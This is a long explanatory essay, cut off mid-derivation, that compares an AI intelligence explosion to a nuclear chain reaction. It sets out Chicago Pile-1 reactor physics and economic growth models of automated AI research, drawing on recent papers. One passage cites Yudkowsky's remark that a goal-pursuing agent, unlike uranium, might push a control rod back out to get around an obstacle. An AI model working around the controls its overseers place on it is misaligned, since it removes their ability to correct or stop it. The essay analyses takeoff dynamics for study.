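# AI self-improvement that raises its own multiplication factor, compared with a nuclear chain reaction

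## How a chain reaction grows in a reactor and what warning its operators get

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better AI systems, which then build still better ones. The statistician I. J. Good used the phrase in 1965. Writers often compare the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of those split more atoms. The comparison holds in two respects. Each process feeds on its own output, and each has a threshold below which it fades and above which it grows by itself.

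Self-improving AI may also differ from a reactor in how its growth rate behaves, which affects how fast it grows and how much warning observers get. In a reactor at low power, the growth rate (the proportional increase per unit of time) does not depend on the number of neutrons. A thousand neutrons take as long to double as a trillion do. If AI progress makes AI research more productive, the growth rate may depend on how much progress has already accumulated. Growth of that kind is super-exponential, and in some simple models it is hyperbolic, so that the modelled quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Whether AI development grows this way is an empirical question. The reactor is easier to start with because physicists can explain exactly why its growth rate stays constant and what its operators can foresee as a result.

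### Two numbers set the pace

When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus may undergo fission, splitting into two lighter nuclei and releasing energy and two or three neutrons. Many of these neutrons cause no further fission because they leak out of the reactor or are absorbed by uranium-238, the reactor's structure or impurities. The multiplication factor, k, accounts for these losses. *Chain Reactions* (2004), a set of reactor-physics course notes, defines it as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If k is below 1, the reactor is subcritical and the neutron population dies away. If k is above 1, the reactor is supercritical and the population grows. If k is exactly 1, the reactor is critical, which is the normal state of a power station running steadily.

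The other number is the generation time, T: the time one trip round the loop takes, from a neutron to its successors. Start with $N_0$ neutrons. One generation later there are $kN_0$, then $k^2N_0$, and so on. A stretch of time t has room for t/T generations, so

$$N(t)=N_0\,k^{t/T}.$$

Put $N(t)=2N_0$ and take logarithms, and the doubling time is

$$t_2=T\,\frac{\ln 2}{\ln k}.$$

The growth rate is $\ln k/T$, or very nearly $(k-1)/T$ when k is close to 1, and does not depend on the starting number N. As long as k and T stay constant, the population grows exponentially, meaning that it doubles at equal intervals.

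All of this depends on k and T staying constant. At low power they do, because neutrons in a reactor almost never collide with each other. Each neutron moves through a lattice of nuclei, and what happens to it depends on which nuclei are there, how they are spaced and how far away the surface is. The probabilities are the same whether there are a thousand other neutrons or a trillion, so k depends only on geometry and materials.

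Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor, was a heap of graphite blocks with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide set in them at regular intervals. A team under the physicist Enrico Fermi built it in a squash court at the University of Chicago in the autumn of 1942. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them much better at splitting uranium-235. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) gives the multiplication factors (k) that the group measured for each lattice, assuming it was infinitely large: 1.067 for the part with metal lumps and 1.039 for the main oxide part. Fermi used the size at which the real pile became critical to calculate an average of about 1.054 for these factors. Neutrons escape through the surface of a real pile, and the finished structure had an effective k of about 1.0006, so roughly one neutron in twenty must have leaked out. Adding a layer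 raised k because neutrons then had further to travel before they could escape. Pushing in a strip of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, lowered it.

Running the pile barely changed k. On its first day it reached about half a watt, or around 16 billion fissions a second at some 200 million electronvolts per fission. Even at that rate for the whole 28 minutes of the run, fewer than one uranium-235 nucleus in ten trillion would have split, and the heat was negligible. Fermi noticed that k varied slightly over time, but he attributed this mainly to atmospheric pressure, since the air inside the pile also absorbs neutrons. In reactors that run hot enough, the reactor's own output does change k, as the example of Chernobyl will show later.

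### Why the pile took minutes to double and not a second

With k = 1.0006, the neutron population doubles in ln 2/ln k ≈ 1,155 generations. How long that takes depends on T, the average time per generation. People can control a reactor by hand only because a small fraction of neutrons are released late, which makes T much longer.

Most of the neutrons from a fission come out at once. These are the prompt neutrons. A small fraction, the delayed neutrons, come out only when certain fragments of the split nucleus decay, and that happens seconds later, sometimes the better part of a minute. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, puts the delayed share at 0.6%; the usual textbook value for uranium-235 is 0.65%. That sounds too small to matter. But the delay is enormous compared with the life of a prompt neutron, which in a large graphite pile is around a thousandth of a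 second. If β is the delayed fraction, τ the mean delay (about 13 seconds for uranium-235) and ℓ the prompt lifetime, the average generation time is

$$T\approx \ell+\beta\tau\approx 0.001+0.006\times 13\approx 0.08\ \text{seconds},$$

or roughly a tenth of a second. Nearly all of it comes from fewer than one neutron in a hundred. With that T, 1,155 generations take about a minute and a half.

Published figures for how fast the pile's intensity actually grew do not quite agree. Fermi says that with all the cadmium out it rose by about a factor of 2 every minute, but a paragraph later he gives the "relaxation time" in the same condition as about two minutes. These figures roughly agree if he meant the time to grow by a factor of e (2.718), since the intensity would then double in 83 seconds. The U.S. Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, which drew on Fermi's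 account, defines the relaxation time as the doubling time, and Yudkowsky also has the pile doubling every two minutes. With k = 1.0006, Fermi's two figures imply average generations of 0.05 and 0.07 seconds, and a two-minute doubling implies 0.10. The delayed-neutron estimate of 0.08 seconds falls within that range. The sources support a doubling time no more precise than "a minute or two", which is enough here.

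Without delayed neutrons, the reaction in the pile would have died out. Yudkowsky correctly calculates that the multiplication factor, k, from prompt neutrons alone was 1.0006 × 0.994, or 0.9946. The reaction needed the delayed neutrons to bring k above 1, so their delay limited how fast it could grow. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) gives this as the reason people can control a reactor, since the k that matters includes the delayed neutrons and the decays that produce them are slow.

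This protection ends once k exceeds 1 by more than the delayed fraction, here about 0.006, because prompt neutrons alone can then sustain the reaction. The reactor is then prompt critical, and the average generation time in the formula above no longer applies. Yudkowsky says that a pile with a prompt k of 1.0006 would have doubled every tenth of a second. That looks about ten times too fast for this pile. It implies a prompt lifetime of just under a ten-thousandth of a second, which suits a water-moderated reactor. In graphite the lifetime is about a thousandth of a second, which gives a doubling time of about one second. His point still holds. If k rises from 1.0006 to about 1.0066, a change of six parts in a thousand, the doubling time falls from a minute and a half to a second, almost entirely because the generation time T is shorter rather than because each neutron has more offspring.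 With all its cadmium out, Chicago Pile-1 was about a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical.

Even then, though, N plays no part. A prompt-critical reactor at constant k grows exponentially, only very fast.

### Seeing the critical point from below

Fermi's team knew where the threshold lay before they reached it. The method rests on the fact that a subcritical pile is not silent. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and each of these starts a short family of descendants. If the source supplies S neutrons per generation, the pile also holds the children of the previous batch, kS, the grandchildren of the one before, k²S, and so on. Since k is below 1, the sum settles at a finite value:

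$$N=S(1+k+k^2+\dots)=\frac{S}{1-k}.$$

*Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, a U.S. Department of Energy training handbook, gives a formula for the steady neutron level of a subcritical reactor, in which the reactor amplifies its neutron source by a factor of 1/(1 − k). The factor is 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Because the neutron count rises so steeply as k nears 1, it is hard to tell from the count itself where the critical point lies. The inverse of the count is easier to use because it is proportional to 1 − k and falls to zero at the critical point. Operators plot the inverse count against whatever they are changing, such as layers, fuel or rod position, and extend a straight line through the points to the axis to estimate where the reactor will become critical. The handbook still lists this exercise, called a 1/M plot, among the skills a trainee should learn.

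Even in a lattice with k of exactly 1, the count at the centre would rise as the pile got bigger, in proportion to the square of its radius R. Fermi divided that effect out by plotting R²/A, where A is the activity, in counts per minute, that the neutrons induced in a small indium foil near the middle. The rows below are a selection from the dozen readings in his table. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the layer at which a straight line through that row and the row above would reach zero.

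| Layers built | Foil count A | R²/A | Critical layer by straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

Fermi put the critical point at about the 56th layer, and the team stopped at the 57th. The warning came early. A photograph in the U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* shows layers 27 to 29 in place on 24 November, so with half the pile built and a week of work left, a straight-line extrapolation was already within seven or eight layers of the correct answer. The errors were also all on the safe side. Each line put the critical point too early, because later layers added less to the effective radius than early ones (about 4 centimetres each near the top, against 7 or 8 near the bottom) and the curve flattened as it fell.

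The method can also make the critical point seem further off than it is, which is dangerous. Fermi noted that close to the critical point, the count takes a long time to reach its final level. Anyone who reads it too soon gets a count that is too low and therefore an inverse that is too high. As a precaution, well before the pile reached the predicted layer, his team inserted cadmium strips, any one of which would have kept it subcritical, and removed them once a day to check how close the pile was to critical.

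### What one reading tells an operator above it

*The First Reactor* (U.S. Department of Energy, 1982), which draws on interviews with more than a dozen of the people present, describes how George Weil pulled out the last rod in steps on 2 December 1942 while Fermi watched the pen that recorded the neutron level. At the first step, Fermi pointed to a spot on the graph and said that the trace would climb to there and level off, and it did. The same thing happened at each later step. Fermi could predict each plateau because each rod position gave a certain k below 1, and the formula above gives the plateau for any such k. At 3:25 in the afternoon, he called for the rod to be pulled out another foot and said that this time the trace would not level off.

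A pile just below the threshold and one just above it produce almost the same pen trace at first, and the difference takes a couple of minutes to show. Suppose two piles start empty with the same neutron source and an average generation time of 0.08 seconds, one with k = 0.9994 and the other with k = 1.0006. After half a minute, the second holds only about a quarter more neutrons than the first. After four minutes, it holds about six times as many. By then the first is close to the plateau where it will stay, while the second keeps climbing without limit.

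Fermi therefore tested the pile by measuring its rate of rise. He used his slide rule to work out the rate over one minute, then again about a minute later, and again after three more minutes. The proportional rate falls towards zero below the critical point, as the plateau approaches, but settles at a constant above it. When his figures stopped changing, he announced that the reaction was self-sustaining and said, "The curve is exponential." The pile ran for 28 minutes before the safety rods went back in.

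The constant he was looking for is now called the reactor period, the time in which the power grows by a factor of e. With small k − 1 it equals T/(k − 1), and the doubling time is 0.69 of it. Operators care about the period because, while k stays fixed, every doubling takes the same time, so one good measurement lets them predict the reactor's power from then on. Ten days after the first run, the team raised the pile's power from half a watt to about 200 watts, a factor of 400, which is 8.6 doublings or six periods. On Fermi's figures for the pile with its cadmium out, the climb would last between nine and twelve minutes, and someone with a stopwatch could have predicted that after the first two.

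The period also shows how far away trouble is. Fermi found that for one of his control rods, the period in minutes was about 230 divided by the rod's distance in centimetres from its critical position. With the rod one centimetre out, the level took nearly four hours to grow by a factor of e; at ten centimetres, it took 23 minutes. To hold the pile at a chosen power, he pulled the rod out, waited a few minutes for the level to rise, and pushed the rod back to the critical position, where the instruments steadied at once. After that, he only had to move the rod a centimetre or two every so often. The U.S. Department of Energy's handbook correctly attributes this manageable pace to the delayed neutrons, but the operator's foresight also depends on k not rising as the neutrons multiply. If k had crept upward, each reading of the period would have been out of date by the time anyone acted on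 it, and would always have overstated the time left.

### From neutrons to minds

Alan Turing compared thinking to a nuclear chain reaction in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, when reactors were still new. He likened an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering a reactor from outside. In most minds the idea causes a small disturbance that dies away, but in a few it sets off a series of further ideas. He then asked whether a machine could be made supercritical in that sense. He described ideas producing more ideas within one mind, but not ideas improving the mind itself.

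Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, used the story of the squash court in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) to show that a process that repeats the same step can still change abruptly at a threshold. A few more bricks separate a k of 0.9994 from one of 1.0006, and a physicist who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have been in for a shock. He called the analogy to self-improving AI inexact and left it as an exercise. One commenter under the post drew a different lesson, that Fermi foresaw the jump because he had a tested model for predicting where it would come, and that a general warning about surprises is no substitute for such a model. In a later paper, Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He wrote that Fermi understood neutrons and uranium well enough to know which rod to pull and how far, but that nobody understands comparably well how hard it is to improve a thinking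 machine, so nobody should expect such exact conclusions about it.

In the 2013 paper Yudkowsky sorted views about AI by their metaphorical k. With k below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle", where each round of self-improvement returns less than the last and the total converges. With k slightly above 1, AI joins the general growth of the economy. With a prompt k well above 1, a system can reinvest its gains at once, in better software or in existing computers, without waiting for new chip factories. The word "prompt" is apt because the generation time separates a fast takeoff from a slow one. Yudkowsky said in a note that he was not arguing by analogy.

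He does not explicitly say in either of these passages that k itself would change, though several of his points bear on it. In 2008 he cautioned that a self-improving AI would lack the reactor's smooth, calculable exponential growth, because a programmer cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to find a new one each time. That is a reason for k to be irregular, and perhaps to fall as the easy improvements run out. He nonetheless suggested that someone taking a broad enough view might ask what the AI's average multiplication factor was, which treats k as a single number. In 2013 he observed that uranium bricks do not push a control rod back out or rearrange themselves to absorb fewer neutrons, as an agent pursuing a goal might. In the agent's case the output does change k, but by getting around an obstacle, which is narrower than a general rise in k with size.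 In his middle scenario, where k is just above 1, the economy's growth rate gradually rises as AI takes over more of the work, which could not happen if k and the generation time were both fixed.

In a November 2008 comment included in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky proposed adding "recursivity" to the economist Robin Hanson's list of things that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest. He defined it as the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for it or a change in its structure. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood. Neutrons feed the reaction in a reactor but, at low power, do not change the reactor's structure. An AI system that improves the research process behind its successors would be like a reaction that rebuilds its reactor while it runs.

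## How AI research can raise its own growth rate

Good argued that such a system was possible in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Good concluded that the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.

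Good's inference that a machine better than every engineer could design a still better machine is hard to fault, but his definition does not settle how much each machine improves on the last or how long the improvement takes. If each gain is half the one before, the total never reaches twice the first gain, however many machines follow. If each machine adds the same percentage in the same time, growth is exponential, as in a reactor with k fixed above 1. The growth rate rises only if later improvements are proportionally larger or come sooner. Researchers now have rough figures for choosing between these cases, which Good did not have.

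### Once round the loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in its present form. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that are automating their own research. The paper concentrates on software (the algorithms, data, code and working methods of AI research) because a company can put an improved system back to work almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

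The loop starts with a stock of chips. Language models produce tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI's chips for running models can produce roughly 10 trillion of them a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours, about the length of a researcher's working day. Chan and colleagues divide the first number by the second to estimate a workforce of about 20 million, within a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes systems that match expert researchers and need no more computing power to run than today's models. Even its low end, 2 million, is far more than the thousands of people who now do this work at the leading companies.

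Write C for the compute available, meaning the computations the chips can do in a day, and A for the efficiency of the software, meaning the research work it gets out of each computation. The AI research labour on hand is then

$$L=CA.$$

That labour goes into finding better software. Suppose it produces a way for the model to do the same work with half the computation. When the company installs the new version on the same chips, A doubles, and so does L. Twice as much labour now goes into finding the next improvement, although the company has not bought a chip or hired anyone. Each improvement therefore helps determine how quickly the next one is found.

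### Feedback and outside pushes

The simplest result of better software is more copies of an AI researcher, and they could come quickly. According to figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, partly because hardware has become cheaper. They calculate that even if efficiency keeps improving only at its current pace, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

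Software can also make each AI researcher better. A more efficient training method lets a company train a more capable system on the same chips. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers then rises in proportion, though they call this assumption potentially questionable. It may underestimate the gain, because many mediocre researchers may never do what one outstanding researcher can. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that a model in which only efficiency improves describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He treats such a model as something of a lower bound, because an AI system could always work on its own intelligence as well.

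That bound is less secure if some research tasks remain beyond AI. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), greater efficiency puts more AI workers on the tasks that AI can already do, while greater capability shrinks the share that only people can do. Research capacity eventually grows at the slower of these two rates, so if efficiency improves faster, the extra AI workers are held up by the remaining human tasks. Ord's bound still holds for the case he was discussing, in which AI already does research as well as people do.

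Automating a larger share of the work is another way AI research can raise its own growth rate. Suppose a project has 100 equal steps that must be done in sequence, and AI completes its steps instantly. If AI does 50 of them, the project runs twice as fast. At 90 steps it runs ten times as fast, and at 99 a hundred times, so automating the last few steps adds far more speed than automating the first fifty. This source of acceleration ends when AI does all the steps, so research can speed up for years during the transition even if a fully automated loop would then slow down.

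Better software may also shorten the cycle. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, note that algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient, and suggest that developers could keep making them faster. This would be like shortening a reactor's generation time T without changing k.

Bought compute, by contrast, resembles the layers of Fermi's pile, which raised k only while people kept adding them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) separates three sources of growth in effective compute. The computation a dollar buys has grown by about 1.5 times a year, investment in hardware by about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms, the software part, by about 3 times. Together they multiply effective compute by about eleven each year. Software contributes 45% of that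 growth on a logarithmic scale. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) assumes a similar share, half, for recent AI progress.

Acceleration therefore starts from a lower base than recent headlines suggest. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, effective compute doubles about every three and a half months, but it would double only every seven and a half months if chips stopped improving and companies stopped buying them. The software loop would have to make up that loss before progress became faster than it is now.

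Whether bought compute counts as an outside push depends on how much the loop includes. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds two slower loops, in which AI improves chip technology and chip production. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add money, since higher output can pay for more research. In a simple simulation in that paper, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors produce a singularity within six years. In this wider system, some compute purchases are part of the feedback. But the narrow loop, with C fixed, shows the mechanism most clearly and is the only one for which anyone has estimated the numbers.

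### The research equation

Economists describe how research effort turns into better technology with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,A^{1-\beta}L^{\lambda}.$$

Here c is a constant, and the exponent λ measures how the pace of research changes when more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the workforce doubles the pace. Below 1, the pace less than doubles, because people duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, $cL^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. For a team of fixed size, the growth rate halves each time A doubles if β = 1, and stays constant if β = 0.

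With a fixed workforce, then, any β above zero slows growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) finds this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken more and more research. It adds that historical estimates for software and AI algorithms also show no self-sustaining acceleration without some further feedback.

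The feedback in question is L = CA. Substituting it into Jones's equation with C fixed gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}=c'A^{1+\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon=\lambda-\beta,$$

where c′ is another constant. The growth rate is now $g=c'A^{\varepsilon}$, so it depends on A, which the reactor's growth rate at low power did not. Doubling A doubles the workforce and so multiplies the pace of research by $2^{\lambda}$. It also makes the next idea harder to find, which divides the growth rate by $2^{\beta}$. The feedback exponent ε is the balance of the two. If it is positive, every doubling leaves A growing faster than before.

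The same balance can be written as the returns ratio, r = λ/β, which makes ε equal to β(r − 1). The ratio is useful because researchers can estimate it from a field's history. Suppose a field's workforce, L, and its software quality, A, have both grown at steady rates. The growth rate of A, $cL^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, can stay constant only if $L^{\lambda}$ and $A^{\beta}$ rise equally fast, which happens when A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of L. Under steady growth, cumulative effort doubles as often as L, so if effort doubled every three years and software quality every two, r would be 1.5.

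(Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. That also has its threshold at 1 but is a different quantity, and the two come out almost equal in the example below only because β there is almost exactly 1.)

This threshold, r = 1, is different from the reactor's threshold, k = 1. If A corresponds to the neutron population and one trip around the loop takes time T, each trip multiplies A by about $e^{gT}$, where g is A's growth rate. This factor is the loop's closest equivalent to k, and it is above 1 whenever there is any progress. A therefore grows whenever k is above 1, but its growth rate rises as A grows only if r is above 1, through a higher k or a shorter T.

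At r = 1, the loop behaves like a reactor at low power, with the same growth rate at every level of A. At r = 0.8, the equation still has A growing without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Chan and colleagues write that AI progress "fades over time" for r below 1, where the quantity that fades is the proportional growth rate. The equation has no counterpart to a subcritical reactor, because software is not lost as neutrons are.

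Purchases of compute can make it hard to tell whether a company's r is above or below 1. If compute C grows at a steady rate and r is below 1, then under the equation software growth settles at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of C. Software therefore grows as fast as compute at r = 0.5 and four times as fast at r = 0.8. A company with r = 0.8 and a large chip budget would show smooth exponential progress while the budget kept growing, then slow down.

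### Solving it

When ε is positive, the equation $dA/dt=c'A^{1+\varepsilon}$ has a simple solution. The quantity $A^{-\varepsilon}$ falls at a constant rate, so it reaches zero on a definite date, and at that date A is infinite:

$$A(t)=A_0\left(1-\frac{t}{T^*}\right)^{-1/\varepsilon},\qquad T^*=\frac{1}{\varepsilon g_0},$$

where $g_0$ is the growth rate at the start. This is hyperbolic growth, and T* is its finite-time singularity. An endless climb fits into a limited time because each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\varepsilon}$, and so the next doubling takes only $2^{-\varepsilon}$ times as long. Infinitely many doublings, each shorter by the same proportion, add up to a finite total, just as a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one.

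Chan and colleagues' central values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give ε = 0.39 and r = 1.39. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply these values to software whose initial growth rate, if held constant, would double it every 4.5 months. They call their numbers illustrations, not forecasts. The first doubling takes only 3.9 months because growth speeds up along the way. The next four take 3.0, 2.3, 1.8 and 1.3 months. Each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, so the whole infinite series is over by month 16.65.

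| Months from start | A under steady growth | A under hyperbolic growth | Hyperbolic growth rate relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 26 | 3.6 |
| 15 | 10 | 380 | 10 |

After three months, the software with a rising growth rate is 5% better than the software with a constant one. It is 25% better after six months and more than four times as good after a year.

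Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence, that hardware speed is limited, and that r must eventually fall below 1 as software nears physical limits. The equation must therefore fail before the date of the singularity, but it may still be useful until then. Ord argues that if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, a hyperbola could fit only a short period and still cover an enormous range of capability.

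Chan and colleagues estimate that AI progress would be ten times as fast as it is now in about 17 months, by which time Li and colleagues' curve is already infinite. The results seem to contradict each other because the two groups use the figure of 4.5 months differently. Li and colleagues treat it as the doubling time at the initial growth rate, while Chan and colleagues treat it as the length of the whole first doubling, which implies a slower start and moves the singularity to month 19. Under the hyperbolic equation, the growth rate reaches ten times its initial value when nine-tenths of the time to T* has passed, whatever ε is. This happens at month 15 under Li and colleagues' convention and month 17 under Chan and colleagues'. At that speed, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

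The starting rate affects T* more than the choice of convention does. At ε = 0.39, T* is 3.7 times the initial doubling time, and estimates of that doubling time differ by a factor of two. Genewein and colleagues' conservative figure of a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year implies a doubling every 7.6 months and a singularity after 28 months. They also cite an estimate of sixfold a year, which implies a doubling time close to the earlier figure of 4.5 months. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress amounted to a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or one doubling about every nine months, which gives a T* of 33 months.

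A one-off change in resources also moves the date of the singularity, but it doesn't prevent it, because the exponent stays the same. Doubling C at the start would multiply the growth rate by $2^{1.4}$, or 2.6, and bring T* forward from 16.65 months to 6.3. Permanently assigning half of the AI labour to other work would push it back to 44 months. Li and colleagues calculate that for diverted labour to prevent the singularity and keep growth only exponential, the diverted share would have to keep rising with A, to 47% when software is ten times as good as today's and 85% when it is a thousand times as good.

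### How firmly the data fix r

The values of λ and β come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI. It uses historical data on three subfields of AI research. Its central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. The 90% intervals that Chan and colleagues report are much wider (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of them extend well below 1.

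The two ends of the first interval for r give very different results if β stays at 1.01 and software again starts out doubling every 4.5 months. With r at 2.09, software becomes infinite in under six months. With r at 0.73, each doubling takes about a fifth longer than the one before, so software becomes about 4.5 times better in the first year, compared with 6.3 times under steady growth.

The central estimate of λ, 1.40, is also odd. In Jones's theory λ is at most 1, because extra researchers can be expected to duplicate some of each other's work. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the workforce multiplies progress by 2.6. Close collaboration might conceivably produce that, but compute grew along with the workforce throughout the period, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger machines. Chan and colleagues raise this problem. Some of the best software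 ideas, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, yield large gains only when there is a great deal of compute to run them on. With C fixed, r would then be lower than the historical data suggest.

How much this matters depends on which number one corrects. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, ε is slightly negative and growth does not accelerate. But steady historical growth constrains r, the ratio of the two exponents, more tightly than it constrains either exponent. If r is right at 1.39 and λ is 1, then β is 0.72, ε is 0.28, and the singularity comes at 23 months instead of 16.65. Whether growth accelerates depends on r, while its speed depends on the size of ε. A dataset can therefore be good evidence that growth will accelerate but poor evidence of how fast.

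Researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as to run the AI systems that think of them. Chan and colleagues leave experimental compute out of their equation for simplicity. Davidson and Houlden include it as a second input that stays constant while AI labour grows. Suppose research effort depends on labour with weight α and on experimental compute with weight 1 − α, and the estimate of r = 1.39 measures the returns to both together. With compute fixed, the relevant ratio is αr, and growth accelerates only if labour's weight is above 72%. Nobody knows what the weight is. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis in which a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need compute in proportion to the largest training runs. They consider it an open question whether experiments need that much. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, and might get better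 at it.

Other errors could make estimates of r too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured the workforce by counting the distinct authors who had published in a field, and that count depends on where one draws the field's boundary. Most estimates also leave out progress after a model's initial training, including better tools and further training on specific skills, and this omission probably makes them too low. The growth equation has a track record only for technologies that improve by a few per cent a year.

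The growth rate also depends on what A measures. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating scale, but exponentially in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct, so saying that intelligence grows at a rising rate has no clear meaning until someone chooses a scale. Defining A as efficiency avoids this problem, because doubling efficiency doubles the workforce. But the size of the workforce depends on how efficiently models run, while the existing estimates of r use how efficiently they are trained. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how similar the returns are for the two kinds of efficiency.

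Taken at face value, the estimates imply that r is probably above 1. They are far too imprecise to support a date, and the figure of 16.65 months is best read as an example of how the equation behaves.

### A rising growth rate without an end date

Even if the growth rate does rise, a singularity need not follow. It followed in the hyperbolic case because the rate rose as a power of A. Ord's counterexample is

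$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A\ln A.$$

The growth rate is ln A, which rises without limit as A does. If B = ln A, the equation becomes dB/dt = B, so B grows exponentially and $A(t)=A_0^{\,e^{t}}$ for any starting value above 1. This double exponential eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential, but A stays finite at every time. The doublings get shorter here too, but not quickly enough for A to become infinite in a finite time. Starting from $A=2^n$, the next doubling takes about 1/n units of time, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

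Ord gives a general test. If dA/dt = f(A), and f is always positive, then the time needed to climb a small step dA is dA/f(A), and the time needed to climb all the way is

$$T^*=\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}.$$

Growth reaches a singularity exactly when this integral is finite. For $f=c'A^{1+\varepsilon}$ it equals $1/(\varepsilon g_0)$, which is finite for any positive ε. For f = A ln A it is infinite, and for f = A(ln A)² it is finite again, so the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow. Ord thinks a process could fall within that range. If the number of AI researchers is proportional to A, and each researcher's productivity grows with the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they pick up ideas from one another, the result is A ln A. He concedes that ideas getting harder to find could easily move a process out of such a narrow range.

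The two kinds of growth can look alike for a long time. For example, the growth rate could start at the same 4.5-month pace as before and begin to rise just as steeply, but rise with the logarithm of A instead of a power: $g=g_0(1+0.39\ln(A/A_0))$. Software would then improve 3.0-fold in six months, compared with 3.1-fold for the hyperbola, and 15-fold in a year, compared with 26-fold. In month 16.65, when the hyperbola reaches infinity, this curve is at 82. It has no vertical asymptote, but that would matter to few people living through such growth, since the curve reaches about 3,900 by the end of the second year.

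The integral runs over every value of A up to infinity, so we can't tell from measurements over a limited range whether it is finite. Ord gives the example of a growth rate that rises from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A grows as $e^{0.05t^2}$, which has no singularity either.

All of these equations also assume that an improvement feeds back into research as soon as it is discovered. In practice there is a delay. Ord and Li et al. both show that any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity, though growth can remain super-exponential.

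## How the length of the development cycle limits acceleration

A better training method helps an AI company find the next one only once the company's staff and AI agents are using a model trained with it. Researchers first test the idea in small experiments, combine it with other changes and train a new model, which can take months. They then evaluate the model, fix its faults and install it for internal use. Some ideas are dropped because they fail a test or nobody can run them safely. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses the term "operational closure" for the share of a potential gain that survives this process, and treats the time the process takes as a separate quantity. A company might lose very little of each gain and still wait half a year for it.

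The length of the development cycle depends on what the company is improving. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord's August 2026 paper, gives decades for designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, months for a better method of initial training, and seconds for a better scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions). Ord compares the feedback to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. People often can't hear steps that short, and a smooth curve describes the rise well enough, but a smooth curve can be badly wrong when each step is a development cycle that lasts months.

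### Why finitely many steps cannot reach infinity

Ord replaces the equation for hyperbolic growth with a rule that works in whole trips round the loop. If $A_n$ is capability after n trips, then

$$A_{n+1}=A_n+f(A_n),$$

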